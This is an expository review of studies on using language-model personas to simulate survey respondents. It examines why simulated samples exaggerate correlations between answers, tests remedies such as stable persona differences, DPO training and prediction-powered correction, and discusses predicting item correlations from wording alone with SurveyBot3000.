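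Li and colleagues have somewhat better evidence, because they varied the persona. When the persona included only sex, race and education, GPT-4 mostly favored leaving abortion to the woman's choice. When they added religion and combined the groups in their real proportions, it mostly favored abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. About half of the real respondents chose the first position and 23% the second. Describing the same population in more detail should not change its overall opinion, so GPT-4 gave religion far too much weight. Models do not always exaggerate differences in this way, however. Xiao and colleagues found that a character's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's answers to moral dilemmas.

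Some models seem to treat questions of opinion as if they had a right answer. Suchecki and Florès cite Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), who found almost no variation in GPT-3.5's answers when they repeatedly asked it certain social-science questions, and called this a "correct answer" effect. GPT-5-mini's repeated answers show a similar pattern. But the label describes the behavior without explaining it, and it doesn't show how much answers should differ between personas.

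In preference training, developers train a model further on people's ratings of its answers. Suchecki and Florès also cite an experiment by Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that such training made outputs less diverse across several tasks than training on example answers alone. Suchecki and Florès acknowledge that this makes preference training a plausible cause but does not show that it narrowed the answers of Gemini or GPT-5-mini.

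Xiao and colleagues found that additional training on role-play narrowed the range of two models' answers on the personality test but widened it on the moral dilemmas. On the personality test, training Llama 3.1 8B on literary characters reduced its coverage from 0.47 to 0.16, and the trained model answered 3 on the five-point scale 84% of the time. Similar training reduced Qwen3-32B's coverage from 0.64 to 0.56.

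All the models in that comparison had already undergone general post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Testing whether those stages cause the narrowing would require base models, which have only learned from text. Suchecki and Florès cite one such study, in which base models matched the distributions of human answers in an American survey panel more closely than their post-trained counterparts did. Xiao and colleagues left base models out because they do not reliably follow persona instructions. A base model might therefore give more varied answers because it ignores the persona, so greater variance alone would not show that it represents people more realistically.

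## Experiments that change how the answers are generated

Comparing a finished simulated sample with a human one can show that the correlations are wrong, but it rarely shows which step caused the error. Generating the sample twice and changing only one thing, such as the number of respondents in each request, is more informative.

### One respondent or ten per request

T. S. Robinson compared requesting one respondent at a time with requesting ten, using 2,000 profiles from the European Social Survey, 100 from each of 20 countries. Each profile listed ten background characteristics, and for each one a model returned nineteen numbers on topics such as trust, political attitudes, well-being and income. Every prompt also included three other people's profiles and real answers as examples. The profiles, examples and questions stayed the same whether the prompt requested one respondent or ten.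 Robinson repeated the comparison three times with each of two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

Before calculating correlations, he subtracted the average for the respondent's country from every answer. Otherwise, trust and income could correlate merely because richer countries have more trusting residents. The 19 variables form 171 pairs. In the table, the error is the average absolute difference between the simulated and human correlations.

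| | Average strength of correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.193 | – |
| Qwen, one respondent per request | 0.360 | 0.183 |
| Qwen, ten per request | 0.459 | 0.278 |
| Llama, one respondent per request | 0.355 | 0.187 |
| Llama, ten per request | 0.596 | 0.415 |

Requesting ten respondents at once instead of one raised the error by 48% to 58% for Qwen and by 114% to 127% for Llama, depending on the run. But one-person requests also produced correlations almost twice as strong as the human ones. Guessing zero for all 171 pairs would give an average error of 0.193, which is the average strength of the human correlations. The error from one-person requests is barely lower than that, and the error from ten-person requests is much higher.

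The exaggerated correlations still rank the pairs in nearly the human order, with a rank correlation of about 0.86 for both models at ten respondents per request. When Robinson multiplied all the correlations in a sample by the single number that brought them closest to the human values, the error fell to about 0.10 for both request sizes. Most of the added error from larger requests is therefore uniform exaggeration. A researcher without human data could not make this correction, because finding the right number requires the human correlations.

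Larger requests did improve the marginal distributions. For Qwen, the average distance between the simulated and human distributions was 11.5% of a question's range with ten respondents per request and 12.7% with one. A researcher who checked only the distributions would choose the request size with the worse correlations.

The effect on correlations was similar in American health data, and it persisted in the European data at a temperature of 0.5. It was less clear in a third dataset, on income and work, where too many of the ten-person requests returned invalid answers and the direction of the effect for Llama varied from run to run.

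### Changing or hiding the earlier answers

In a request for ten people, the model generates the tenth person's answers after the other nine people's. To test whether those earlier answers cause the exaggeration, Robinson wrote them himself and had the model generate only the tenth person's. The ten profiles in the prompt were identical except for an ID number.

In the health version, each of the nine people had a body mass index (BMI) and a number of minutes spent sitting per day. In one condition, people with a higher BMI sat for longer. In another, he assigned the same sitting times in the opposite order, so that people with a higher BMI sat for less time. This changed which values belonged to the same person but kept each variable's distribution the same. He repeated this with the nine people in different orders and calculated the correlation between BMI and sitting time across the generated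 tenth respondents.

For Qwen, the correlation was 0.963 after the positive pairing and −0.670 after the negative one. For Llama, it was 0.837 and −0.329. A version about trust in parliament and in the judiciary gave similar results for Qwen (0.985 and −0.647), while Llama's correlation fell from 0.725 to roughly zero. Since all the profiles were the same, differences between personas could not have produced any of these correlations. This design probably made the effect larger, because differences between real profiles would also cause the model's answers to vary.

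The model could have produced this result without inferring that BMI and sitting time were related. Each order ends with a different person, and a model could continue the two lists of numbers separately. If both lists ended on high values, it might give the tenth person high values too, which would create a correlation across orders. Robinson therefore subtracted the average answer for each order. The positive pairing still led to higher correlations than the negative one, so continuing the lists cannot be the whole explanation, but Robinson does not settle what else contributes.

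In a further test, he had the model generate the earlier respondents itself, then blocked their answers from influencing the target respondent. The table shows Qwen's correlation error on the health data by the target respondent's position in the request.

| Position in the request | Earlier answers visible | Earlier answers hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.324 | 0.213 |
| Fifth | 0.374 | 0.210 |
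| Tenth | 0.367 | 0.197 |

Even a single earlier respondent increased the error, although one person's answers cannot show a correlation. One possible explanation is that the model makes the second person differ from the first in several ways at once. Hiding the answers also reduced Llama's error, from 0.577 to 0.300.

However, hiding the earlier answers made the marginal distributions worse, by 8% to 11% for Qwen on the health data. Some of the improvement in correlations may also come from a general weakening of the correlations, which reduces error whenever they are too strong. Llama's error nearly halved, but its correlations followed the human pattern slightly less closely than before (0.723 instead of 0.749). For Qwen, the tenth person's correlations followed the human pattern more closely (0.894 instead of 0.848).

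Robinson also tried to repair ten-person samples after generating them, by adjusting the answers until their correlations resembled those from one-person requests. The correlation error fell for both models on all three datasets, but the marginal error rose every time. Weakening all correlations by the same factor helped almost as much as adjusting each pair separately. Some regressions became less accurate even though the correlations had improved. For Qwen's data on income and work, the average error in the coefficients rose from 0.032 to 0.124.

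### Why noisier answers look better

Researchers who find simulated people too uniform usually raise the temperature, tell the model to be less stereotypical or add a backstory. Bang and colleagues tested these remedies on three American surveys. In the one they used most, 622 people answered 14 questions on climate change, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes.

When models were given ordinary demographic profiles, which included party and ideology, their answers on different issues correlated 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly as people's answers did. The ratio was 1.6 to 2.4 for Qwen3.8-27B and 2.0 to 3.2 for Gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model from Google. It was highest for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, which was tested on one survey.

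The table gives Qwen's results on that main survey. Bang and colleagues first adjusted the answers so that, within each party, the distribution of answers to each question matched the human one. The first column is the overall distance between the simulated and human correlations. The other columns give the strength of correlations between issues, and the test-retest reliability, as multiples of the human values.

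| Source of the answers | Distance from human correlations | Correlation between issues | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Demographic profile | 1.65 | 1.21 | 0.52 |
| Profile, higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Profile, diversity instruction | 1.52 | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| First-person backstory | 1.51 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Profile and generated life story | 1.46 | 1.02 | 0.43 |
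| Life story matched to a respondent afterwards | 1.87 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

With the diversity instruction and the generated life story, reliability was only 33% to 59% of the human level (last column), even though the first two columns suggest that both methods worked. When real people answered the same questions ten days later, they changed sides on 8.1% of them. Qwen's simulated people changed sides on 15% to 18%, although nothing had happened to them between the two rounds. Random answers had weakened the correlations, as in the earlier invented example of added noise.

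The diversity instruction may add noise because it reminds the model that "real people often hold mixed views" without specifying the issues on which this particular person disagrees with their party. The model can only make unusual answers more likely on every issue, so the person may disagree with the party on taxes in one run and on climate in the next. The generated life stories stay the same between runs, but they reveal little about someone's views on taxes because Bang and colleagues had the model leave political issues out of them.

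To check that noise was responsible, they removed it by making each persona choose its most likely answers nearly every time. Reliability rose close to the human level, but correlations between issues rose to 1.6–1.9 times the human strength, and their distance from the human correlations grew to 2.2–2.5. The remedies had not made the simulated people's underlying views any less uniform.

This account fits Qwen better than Gemma. Gemma's answers were so predictable that raising the temperature hardly changed them. With most remedies, Gemma's reliability stayed between 0.85 and 0.98 of the human level, but correlations between issues were still at least 1.7 times too strong. A researcher could therefore have noticed, without testing reliability, that most remedies failed on Gemma.

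### Giving each persona stable differences

Bang and colleagues propose writing the differences into the persona so that they stay the same every time it answers. Their method, Latent-Predisposition Personas, adds invented characteristics to the usual demographic profile. They draw these characteristics at random, without looking at the real person's answers.

The first addition is a sentence on how closely the person follows politics. It describes engagement as high for 25% of personas, medium for 35% and low for 40%. The second addition is a set of six broad values, such as tradition, security and personal success, each rated as not very, somewhat or very important. These ratings are unrelated to party, so they can make two members of the same party differ on several issues at once.

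The most important addition is a list of issue deviations. For each issue, they draw a number z from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold k, which depends on engagement, determines what the prompt contains:

- if |z| < 0.4k, the person's views are about the same as those of people with similar politics
- if |z| is between 0.4k and 1.2k, they are somewhat more liberal or conservative
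- if |z| > 1.2k, they are noticeably more liberal or conservative

For people with low engagement, k is 0.6, so they differ noticeably on 47% of issues and agree with their side on 19%. For people with medium engagement, k is 1.6, so they differ noticeably on 5% and agree with their side on 48%. Highly engaged people have no deviations. This follows Converse's argument that constraint is concentrated among the politically engaged. One resulting persona is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics and is noticeably more liberal than similar people on regulating banks but noticeably more conservative on taxes.

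Bang and colleagues sharpen the model's probabilities for the answer options by raising each one to the power 1/τ, with τ = 0.15, and rescaling them to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.97, 0.03 and 0.002, so the persona nearly always gives the same answer.

Finally, they calibrate the answers to published survey tables, either for the whole sample or for each party. If 70% of simulated Democrats agree with a statement but only 50% of real Democrats do, calibration changes two in seven of the simulated Democrats' "agree" answers to "disagree". Personas that were more likely than others to agree remain so, which preserves much of the relationship between questions.

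In the earlier decomposition, the method moves some of the residual variation into the persona, where it is stable. The issue deviations are independent, so they add variance to each answer but hardly any covariance between issues. Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, whose stable individuality was mostly specific to particular questions.

Noise alone can lower the correlation error, so a fair comparison has to hold reliability constant. The table compares the methods at 90% of human reliability. The third survey covers opinions on federal spending. Lower numbers are better, and they are comparable only within a survey.

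| Survey and model | Two samples of real people | Stable differences | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main survey, Qwen | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| Main survey, Gemma | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Federal spending, Qwen | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Federal spending, Gemma | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

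The new personas did best in all six cases, although their lead in the last one could be due to chance. The settings were chosen on half of the main survey and kept for the other surveys and for Gemma, with only the names of the issues changed, so the improvement is not just a product of tuning to one dataset. But the error is still 1.3 to 2.2 times the distance between two samples of real people. The calibration tables also came from the other half of each survey, which makes the task easier than using tables from a different poll.

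It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the language model. In another test on the main survey, Bang and colleagues left the invented characteristics out of the prompt and used them to shift the answer probabilities directly. For Qwen, this gave an error of 1.74 at human-level reliability, close to the 1.65 with the full prompt and well below the 2.51 for demographic profiles. Most of the gain on Qwen therefore came from random numbers the researchers supplied. Adding independent deviations to simulated people who are too similar weakens the correlations between issues almost automatically, so the improvement is little evidence that Qwen has learned how people's opinions are related.

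The language model has a larger role with Gemma. Directly shifting Gemma's probabilities achieved almost nothing (2.46), while putting the characteristics in the prompt gave 1.70. But with the characteristics in the prompt, the simulated people were too stable, changing sides on 0.4% of questions instead of 8.1%.

The method's deviations are invented, so they cannot help predict what a particular person thinks. A researcher must also name every issue in advance, because deviations stated for some issues do not carry over to others.

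The method also does not make simulated people react to messages as real people do. In the federal spending survey, reading a news story about an issue such as crime shifted real people's answers on that issue by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The answers of Qwen's demographic personas shifted by 0.64, and those of the new personas by 0.39 to 0.48.

### A newer model or a different procedure

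GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme of the three models on every measure. Party explained 7.6 times as much of the variance in its answers as in people's answers, and the standard deviation of its answers within a party was less than half that of people's. These results don't establish that more capable models make worse simulated samples.

The comparison does not support that conclusion because the procedure also differed. Bang and colleagues drew each answer from Qwen and Gemma independently, but GPT-6.1-Sol returned all 14 of a person's answers in one call, so shared context may have strengthened its correlations.

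Robinson's experiments don't show how much this matters, because he always kept one person's questions together. He cites two studies that grouped or separated the questions, and they reached opposite conclusions. Having Qwen answer all 14 questions in one call would be a simple way to separate the effect of the procedure from that of the model.

On GPT-6.1-Sol, the stable differences reduced the correlation error from 3.91 to 2.47 when calibration used figures for the whole sample, but increased it from 1.91 to 2.22 when calibration used figures for each party. The researchers could not use sharpening because they had no access to the model's answer probabilities.

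### Training the model instead of changing the prompt

If prompts are not enough, researchers can train the model further on human answers. Shi and Haupt (2026) tried this in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* after finding that models exaggerate how strongly professional philosophers' profiles predict their views. They built personas from the public profiles of 277 philosophers, including their specialties and where they earned their doctorates, and asked 100 questions from a survey of the profession. The strongest correlation between a profile attribute and a philosophical position was 0.57 in the human sample and 0.93 for GPT-5.1.

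Shi and Haupt then trained Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer in a pair to the other. They used 3,434 real answers from philosophers as the preferred answers and reversed each one to make the rejected answer, for example by changing "accept" to "reject".

After training, the distribution of correlations was closer to the human one. The gap fell from 0.155 to 0.062 on a measure where 0 means identical. But the answers varied less. The average variance per question fell from 0.042 to 0.028, compared with 0.062 among people, and every simulated philosopher gave the same answer on 15 of the 100 questions.

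The DPO formula suggests why this might happen. Suppose 60% of philosophers with a certain profile accept a claim, 40% reject it, and the model starts out giving both answers equal probability. DPO then minimizes

−0.6 × log σ(h) − 0.4 × log σ(−h), where h = β × log(odds of accepting)

Here σ(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−h), and β is a setting that limits how far the model can move from its starting point. The minimum is at σ(h) = 0.6, where the odds of accepting are 1.5^(1/β). Shi and Haupt set β to 0.1, which makes the odds 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so training to the minimum would turn a 60% majority into 98% of the model's answers. Their short training run probably stopped well before that point. With a β of 1, training to the minimum would have preserved the 60 to 40 split in this example. The collapse may therefore depend on this one setting rather than being a general effect of training on human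 answers.

DPO also did little to improve how well the simulation reproduced which questions go together. The match between individual simulated and human correlations rose only from 0.064 to 0.083. The human data may be part of the problem, because the philosophers left 81% of the answers blank. If the blanks were spread at random, only about ten people would have answered any given pair of questions, and even a perfect simulation could match such noisy correlations only loosely.

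Training on ordinary text instead of survey answers has not solved the problem either. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* compares persona prompts with OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the small model Phi-3, each trained on Reddit posts from one group, such as Germans or conservatives. For eight of ten groups, OpinionGPT came closer than persona prompts to the human answer distributions. But its correlations between questions matched the human pattern less well, scoring 0.090, compared with 0.158 for persona prompts and 0.999 for two random halves of the human survey.

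The researchers suggest that separately trained versions may diverge, whereas one model with different prompts keeps a common basis for all groups. But the evidence for ranking the two methods is thin. Each correlation is based on the averages of only ten groups, so one badly simulated group could change many of them. The study also used a single small model, though it does show that both methods failed for that model.

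### Correcting the results with human answers

The remedies so far are meant to make simulated people more realistic. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue that no such improvement can guarantee a correct estimate on a new question. Even small errors can bias a result if they are related to the variables in the analysis. Suppose a model predicts donations that are $2 too high for Republicans and $2 too low for Democrats. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is right, but the difference between the parties is off by $4.

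High accuracy does not prevent this. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model predicted a yes-or-no label correctly 90% of the time. Using its predictions in a regression produced a bias of about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To rule out such bias, a researcher would have to know how the model's errors relate to the variables of interest, and a researcher who knew that would have little need for simulated responses.

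The alternative is to measure the errors in a sample of real people. One method, prediction-powered inference, needs n people who have answered the questions, simulated answers for those same people, and simulated answers for a larger number N of other people from the same population. The corrected average is

average of the n human values − λ × (average of their n simulated values − average of the N other simulated values)

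The same idea works for correlations, because a correlation is the average product of two standardized answers. Suppose the average product is 0.24 for 200 real people, 0.60 for simulated versions of them and 0.56 for 10,000 other simulated people. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.24 − (0.60 − 0.56) = 0.20. The model exaggerates the correlation in both simulated figures, so the exaggeration cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference of 0.04 is evidence that these 200 people happen to show a slightly stronger relationship than the population.

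This makes the estimate valid in large samples however bad the model is, as long as the two groups come from the same population and the model was not trained on their answers. The researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the simulation is useless, λ is close to zero and the result is essentially the human estimate, so in large samples the simulation should not make the estimate worse.

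Design-based supervised learning starts with the simulated average and subtracts the error found in the human sample, which requires knowing each person's chance of being in that sample. Plug-in correction trains a second model to predict the language model's error from people's characteristics, so it works only if that second model is accurate.

The gains have been modest so far. In one application that Hullman and colleagues cite, researchers combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions alone, a gain of about 13%. Another team used 100 human answers from each of two large surveys and gained up to 14%.

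The gain depends on how well the simulation predicts individuals. If n real people are combined with many more simulated ones, and the real and simulated values correlate at c, the estimate is roughly as precise as one from n / (1 − c²) real people. In the European comparison, Gemini's answers correlated at 0.28 with those of the matching people. At that correlation, adding simulated answers to those of 1,000 real people would estimate an average answer about as precisely as 1,085 real people would.

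The gain is much smaller for a correlation between two attitudes, because the simulation has to predict the product of two answers. If its predictions correlate with each real answer at 0.28 and the answers are roughly normally distributed, they correlate with the product at only about 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.08. Adding the simulation to a survey of 1,000 people then gives about the same precision as surveying 1,006. The gain should be larger if one variable is a known attribute such as age, since the model has to predict only the other.

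The human sample must also include people who answered both questions and be large enough to measure the model's error. Hullman and colleagues stress that no method guarantees an unbiased estimate in a single finite sample. With 100 people, the estimate of a true correlation of 0.20 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.19, and adding simulated people who predict individuals this poorly would barely reduce it.

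## Predicting human correlations from wording alone

The correlations in a simulated sample may depend little on the simulated people. A language model can estimate how strongly people's answers to two questions correlate by comparing the questions' wording, without answering either. Ordinary people can also guess these correlations well.

### A model that never answers a question

Hommel and Arslan, in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales from text alone*, trained a model for this purpose and named it SurveyBot3000. Their paper is a registered report, which means that reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected the data for the final test. SurveyBot3000 is a sentence transformer, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers instead of continuing it. Each questionnaire item becomes a vector of 768 numbers.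 The predicted correlation between two items with vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine = Σuᵢvᵢ / √(Σuᵢ² × Σvᵢ²)

This is the formula for Pearson's correlation, applied to numbers that describe the text of the item. Pearson's correlation normally uses respondents' answers, measured from the mean, but here there are no respondents.

Hommel and Arslan started from a freely available model that was bad at recognizing opposites. It rated "I am the life of the party" as slightly more similar to "I keep in the background" (0.35) than to "I make friends easily" (0.32). To correct this, they used about 570,000 sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. They took the original model's similarity for each pair, made it negative if the sentences contradicted each other, and trained the model to reproduce these adjusted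 values.

The original model was also too sensitive to incidental words. "I often feel blue" scored about as similar to "I often forget to put things back in their proper place" as to another item from the same depression scale, presumably because of the word "often". Hommel and Arslan therefore trained the model further on 74,339 correlations between items from 29 public datasets, each with at least 300 respondents. The resulting model, SurveyBot3000, predicts the correlation between two new items from their wording alone, having learned only from human answers to other items.

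They first tested it on 87,153 pairs of items from a personality survey, having kept all of the survey's items out of the training data. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the predicted and human correlations, after allowing for sampling error in the human data. Accuracy was 0.71 for pairs of items and 0.89 for pairs of scales.

The final test used new answers to 246 items from personality, clinical, social and occupational psychology and attitude research. The sample was 387 Americans after careless respondents were excluded. Accuracy fell to 0.59 for the 30,135 item pairs and 0.84 for pairs of scales, compared with about 0.33 and 0.50 for the original model. Squaring 0.59 and 0.84 shows that the wording explained about 35% of the variation in the human correlations between items and 71% of that between scales. Correlations between scales are probably easier to predict because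 averaging several items cancels some of each item's peculiarities.

The researchers departed from their plan in several ways. For example, they relaxed their original exclusion rules, which would have left only 136 of 470 participants. Item accuracy stayed between 0.57 and 0.59 under every set of rules they tried. Because of a miscommunication, they also filed only the item predictions before collecting the data, so the result for scales is slightly less secure.

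### Where the wording is not enough

SurveyBot3000 is much better at ranking correlations than at estimating their size. Its typical error for a pair of items was 0.17, almost as large as the typical human correlation of 0.20 in the European comparison. For correlations between two scales, Hommel and Arslan estimate that a negative prediction is about as precise as a result from a survey of 80 people, and a positive prediction only as precise as one from a survey of 20.

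It also still gets the sign of the human correlation wrong in 19% of its positive item predictions and 16% of its negative ones. Correcting all the signs by hand would raise its accuracy for items by 0.11.

Accuracy varied widely between fields. Without a correction for sampling error, it was 0.75 within occupational psychology but 0.34 within attitudes. Accuracy was lower for attitudes partly because attitude items correlate weakly with one another, which leaves less variation to predict. The errors for attitudes were about average in size. Hommel and Arslan left out scales on specific social attitudes, so their test gives little evidence about correlations between views on issues such as abortion and taxes.

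Even so, we could use the vectors to produce a simulated sample with no personas in it. Scale each item's vector to length 1, represent each respondent by 768 independent random numbers g from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and calculate the answer to an item as

answer = Σuᵢgᵢ

Across many respondents, the answers to each item have a variance of 1, and the correlation between the answers to two items is Σuᵢvᵢ, which is the cosine. The resulting data file would have all of SurveyBot3000's fairly realistic correlations, although each respondent is only a list of random numbers.

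### Guessing correlations

General-purpose chat models can estimate correlations without this special training. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) used 249 pairs of items from a large personality inventory, including the pair "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". In the study, 254 laypeople and 272 academics in psychology and behavioral science each guessed the correlations for about 30 pairs, on a slider from −1 to 1. The laypeople first had to read a short introduction to correlations and answer questions about it.

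GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both from 2024, estimated all 249 correlations, as did PersonalityMap, a specialized network trained on 992,003 correlations between other item pairs. The paper lists PersonalityMap's developer, the company Spark Wave, as an author affiliation.

The first column of the table shows how far a typical person's guesses, or those from a single model run, were from the human correlations. For the second column, the researchers took the median guess for each pair and correlated these medians with the human correlations.

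| Source of the guesses | Average error | Correlation of median guesses with human values |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Academics | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| PersonalityMap | 0.07 | 0.91 |

The laypeople's guesses were often far off in size, but their medians came close to the right pattern. Much of this accuracy comes from combining many guesses, which cancels individual errors. The uncombined guesses correlated with the human values at 0.68. Simulated samples often also have a good pattern but poor sizes. Since laypeople produced this result by guessing, a model could produce it without simulating anybody.

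These figures are much better than the 0.59 for SurveyBot3000, but they come from an easier test. Schoenegger and colleagues chose a third of their pairs from correlations below −0.2 and a third from those above 0.2. Most pairs in an ordinary questionnaire have correlations closer to zero, which makes them harder to put in order. SurveyBot3000 also did well when they tested it on their pairs, but its training data had included those pairs, so the result is weak evidence of how well it predicts new ones.

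The training text of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus might likewise have included the inventory's results, although the researchers could not find these particular correlations in any public source. This objection applies less to an experiment with newly written questions. According to ITEdgeNews' *ChatGPT can generate personality tests and predict human responses, study finds*, GPT-4 wrote one questionnaire from a manual of psychiatric disorders and another from astrology, then predicted the average answers and the correlations between questions before anyone had taken either questionnaire. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* reports the researchers' warning that correctly predicting average answers doesn't show that a questionnaire measures differences between individuals.

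Schoenegger and colleagues gave the chat models the same instructions for every pair of items, which were to reason about the two items as an expert psychologist. A model can therefore predict roughly how answers to two items will correlate without being given any personas. If the same model later fills in questionnaires for a thousand personas and the correlations roughly match the human pattern, the match is not evidence that the model needed the personas.

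### Ratings of near-strangers

Psychologists faced a similar problem with human raters. In 1966, Frank Passini and Warren Norman had students rate the personalities of people they had barely met. The ratings still formed the usual five factors. The students can hardly have known how responsible or emotionally stable these people were, so much of the pattern must have come from their own ideas about which traits go together. A model given a short persona is in much the same position, since it has a few facts about somebody and must fill in the rest.

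The pattern also depends on the terms that raters receive. Bond and Shiraishi (1976) repeated Norman's procedure in Japan, where students rated their peers. They found five factors generally similar to Norman's when they used his scales, but only three, which they called toughness, likableness and extroversion, when they used descriptions of behavior from another set of scales. The two sets probably differed in content as well as in wording, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wording.

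The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade drew a more radical conclusion in 1979 and 1980. They argued that people who rate someone from memory rely mostly on how similar the descriptions are in meaning, rather than recalling how often the behaviors really occurred together. If "friendly" and "helpful" mean similar things, a rater who remembers someone as friendly will also remember them as helpful. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, summarize the claim as implying that personality traits are largely a fiction that people's concepts support.

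Romer and Revelle reject this conclusion. They argue that meaning affects how people observe behavior as well as how they recall it, so a record made on the spot is not a neutral standard for judging memory. For example, an observer who must assign each act to one category might see someone insult a colleague and tick "insults" but not "is hostile". The record would then show the two as separate, although the act was an example of both. A later rater who calls the person insulting and hostile has not necessarily misremembered.

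Semin and Greenslade, in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, narrowed the claim differently, proposing that similarity of meaning affects ratings on adjectives for traits but not on verbs for behavior. If they are right, a questionnaire full of trait adjectives is an especially weak test of a simulated sample, and questions about specific acts would be a better one.

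These studies concerned ratings of other people. In 2014, Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary survey answers in research on organizations. They predicted the answers from the similarity of the items, using latent semantic analysis, an older technique that infers the similarity of words from the texts in which they appear. Hommel and Arslan describe the results of such early methods as moderately useful. If respondents also rely on the meaning of the items when they answer, the human correlations partly reflect how people interpret the items, and a model may reproduce them by interpreting the items in a similar way.

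### Why a predictable correlation can still be true

Some pairs of items correlate because they make almost the same claim. Schoenegger and colleagues' list pairs "I jump into things without thinking" with "I act without thinking". Anyone who agrees with one and rejects the other has probably misread an item, so we learn little about personality from a strong correlation between them.

Other pairs do not overlap in this way. Being easily stirred up, for example, does not mean worrying about things one has said. If people who report one tend to report the other, that is a fact about people, and anyone who writes about anxious relatives or fictional characters may record it. A model can learn the connection from such text, which makes the correlation predictable from the wording. The correlation is still real, just as the link between fever and chills is real even though a reader could predict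 it from medical texts.

Whether this counts as prediction from meaning depends partly on how meaning is defined. One reviewer of Hommel and Arslan's paper, whose comments appear with Vuorre (2025), *Using large language models to predict relationships among survey scales and items*, objected that the model may use more than the items' meaning, such as which items appear together in studies or how socially desirable they are. Hommel and Arslan responded by searching the original model's training text for leaked results, and argue that leakage did not explain the accuracy of their predictions. But they also define meaning broadly, as all the patterns of context in which words occur, so knowledge of which traits people have together counts as part of the words' meaning.

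Text also records false beliefs about people, such as stereotypes, and a model may learn these just as well as true ones. Successfully predicting a correlation from wording therefore does not explain why two items correlate among people. A model that interprets questionnaires well would produce a realistic table of correlations across personas, so such a table cannot by itself show that anything has the traits in question. SurveyBot3000 also produces a realistic table, though no one would attribute those traits to it.

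### What would count against this account

The account would be in trouble if simulated samples reproduced human correlations that wording does not predict. To test this, a researcher could list the correlation for every pair of items in three versions: the human one (h), the one from the simulated sample (s) and the one predicted from wording (w). The partial correlation measures how well the simulated values match the human ones after removing what both share with the predictions:

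partial r = (r_sh − r_sw × r_hw) / √[(1 − r_sw²)(1 − r_hw²)]

Suppose predictions from wording correlate at 0.59 with the human values, as SurveyBot3000's did, and at 0.80 with the simulated values (an invented figure). Wording alone would then produce a correlation of 0.80 × 0.59 = 0.47 between the simulated and human values. If the actual correlation were 0.60, the partial correlation controlling for the wording predictions would be 0.26, so the simulation would contain some further information about people.

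But a better model than SurveyBot3000 might have predicted that remainder from wording too. A stricter test would replace SurveyBot3000's predictions with direct estimates of the correlations from the model that generated the sample. If the sample still came closer to the human correlations than those estimates did, the personas would have contributed something. The human data should also be newer than the model, to rule out memorized results.

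Opinion surveys are the most promising place to look for correlations that similarity of meaning, in the narrow sense, cannot explain. A question about abortion does not suggest an answer about taxes, yet models link the two, even more strongly than people do. But a well-read person knows which opinions American liberals and conservatives hold, and could guess this correlation without imagining any respondents.

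Some findings from the earlier comparisons favor the wording account. Models gave too little weight to a person's country in the European data and to personal networks in the misinformation surveys. In both cases, they underestimated a real relationship that the wording of the question did not suggest.

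## Whether correlations across personas measure the model's own dispositions

If agreeable people tend to be unaggressive, and a model's agreeable personas also give unaggressive answers, the questionnaire still may not measure agreeableness in the model. Concluding that it does requires both that the correlations match, which researchers can check, and that a correlation across personas means the same thing as a correlation across people. Most of the published dispute is about the match, but the inference could fail even if the match were perfect.

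### The best case for a trait in the model

Serapio-García and colleagues give the most careful defense of personality tests for models. They combined 50 invented characters with different wordings of the instructions to make 1,250 prompts, and used each prompt with all 419 items from two personality tests and eleven related questionnaires. They could then treat each prompt as one person who had answered every item.

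Each item was sent in a separate prompt and the model's most probable option was taken as the answer, so the prompt determined every answer. The correlations therefore reflect only differences between personas, with no random variation in a persona's answers to weaken them.

A model had to pass four checks. The items of each scale had to be internally consistent. Scores for the same trait on the two personality tests, one with 300 items and one with 44, had to correlate strongly (convergent validity). These correlations had to exceed those between different traits by at least 0.40 on average (discriminant validity). Each trait also had to relate to scores on the other questionnaires as it does among people, for example agreeableness to aggression (criterion validity).

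The table shows two of these checks for some of the 18 models. Instruction tuning is further training on examples of instructions and responses.

| Model | Instruction-tuned | Same trait on both tests | Lead over different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | no | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | yes | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | yes | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | no | 0.00 | −0.02 |
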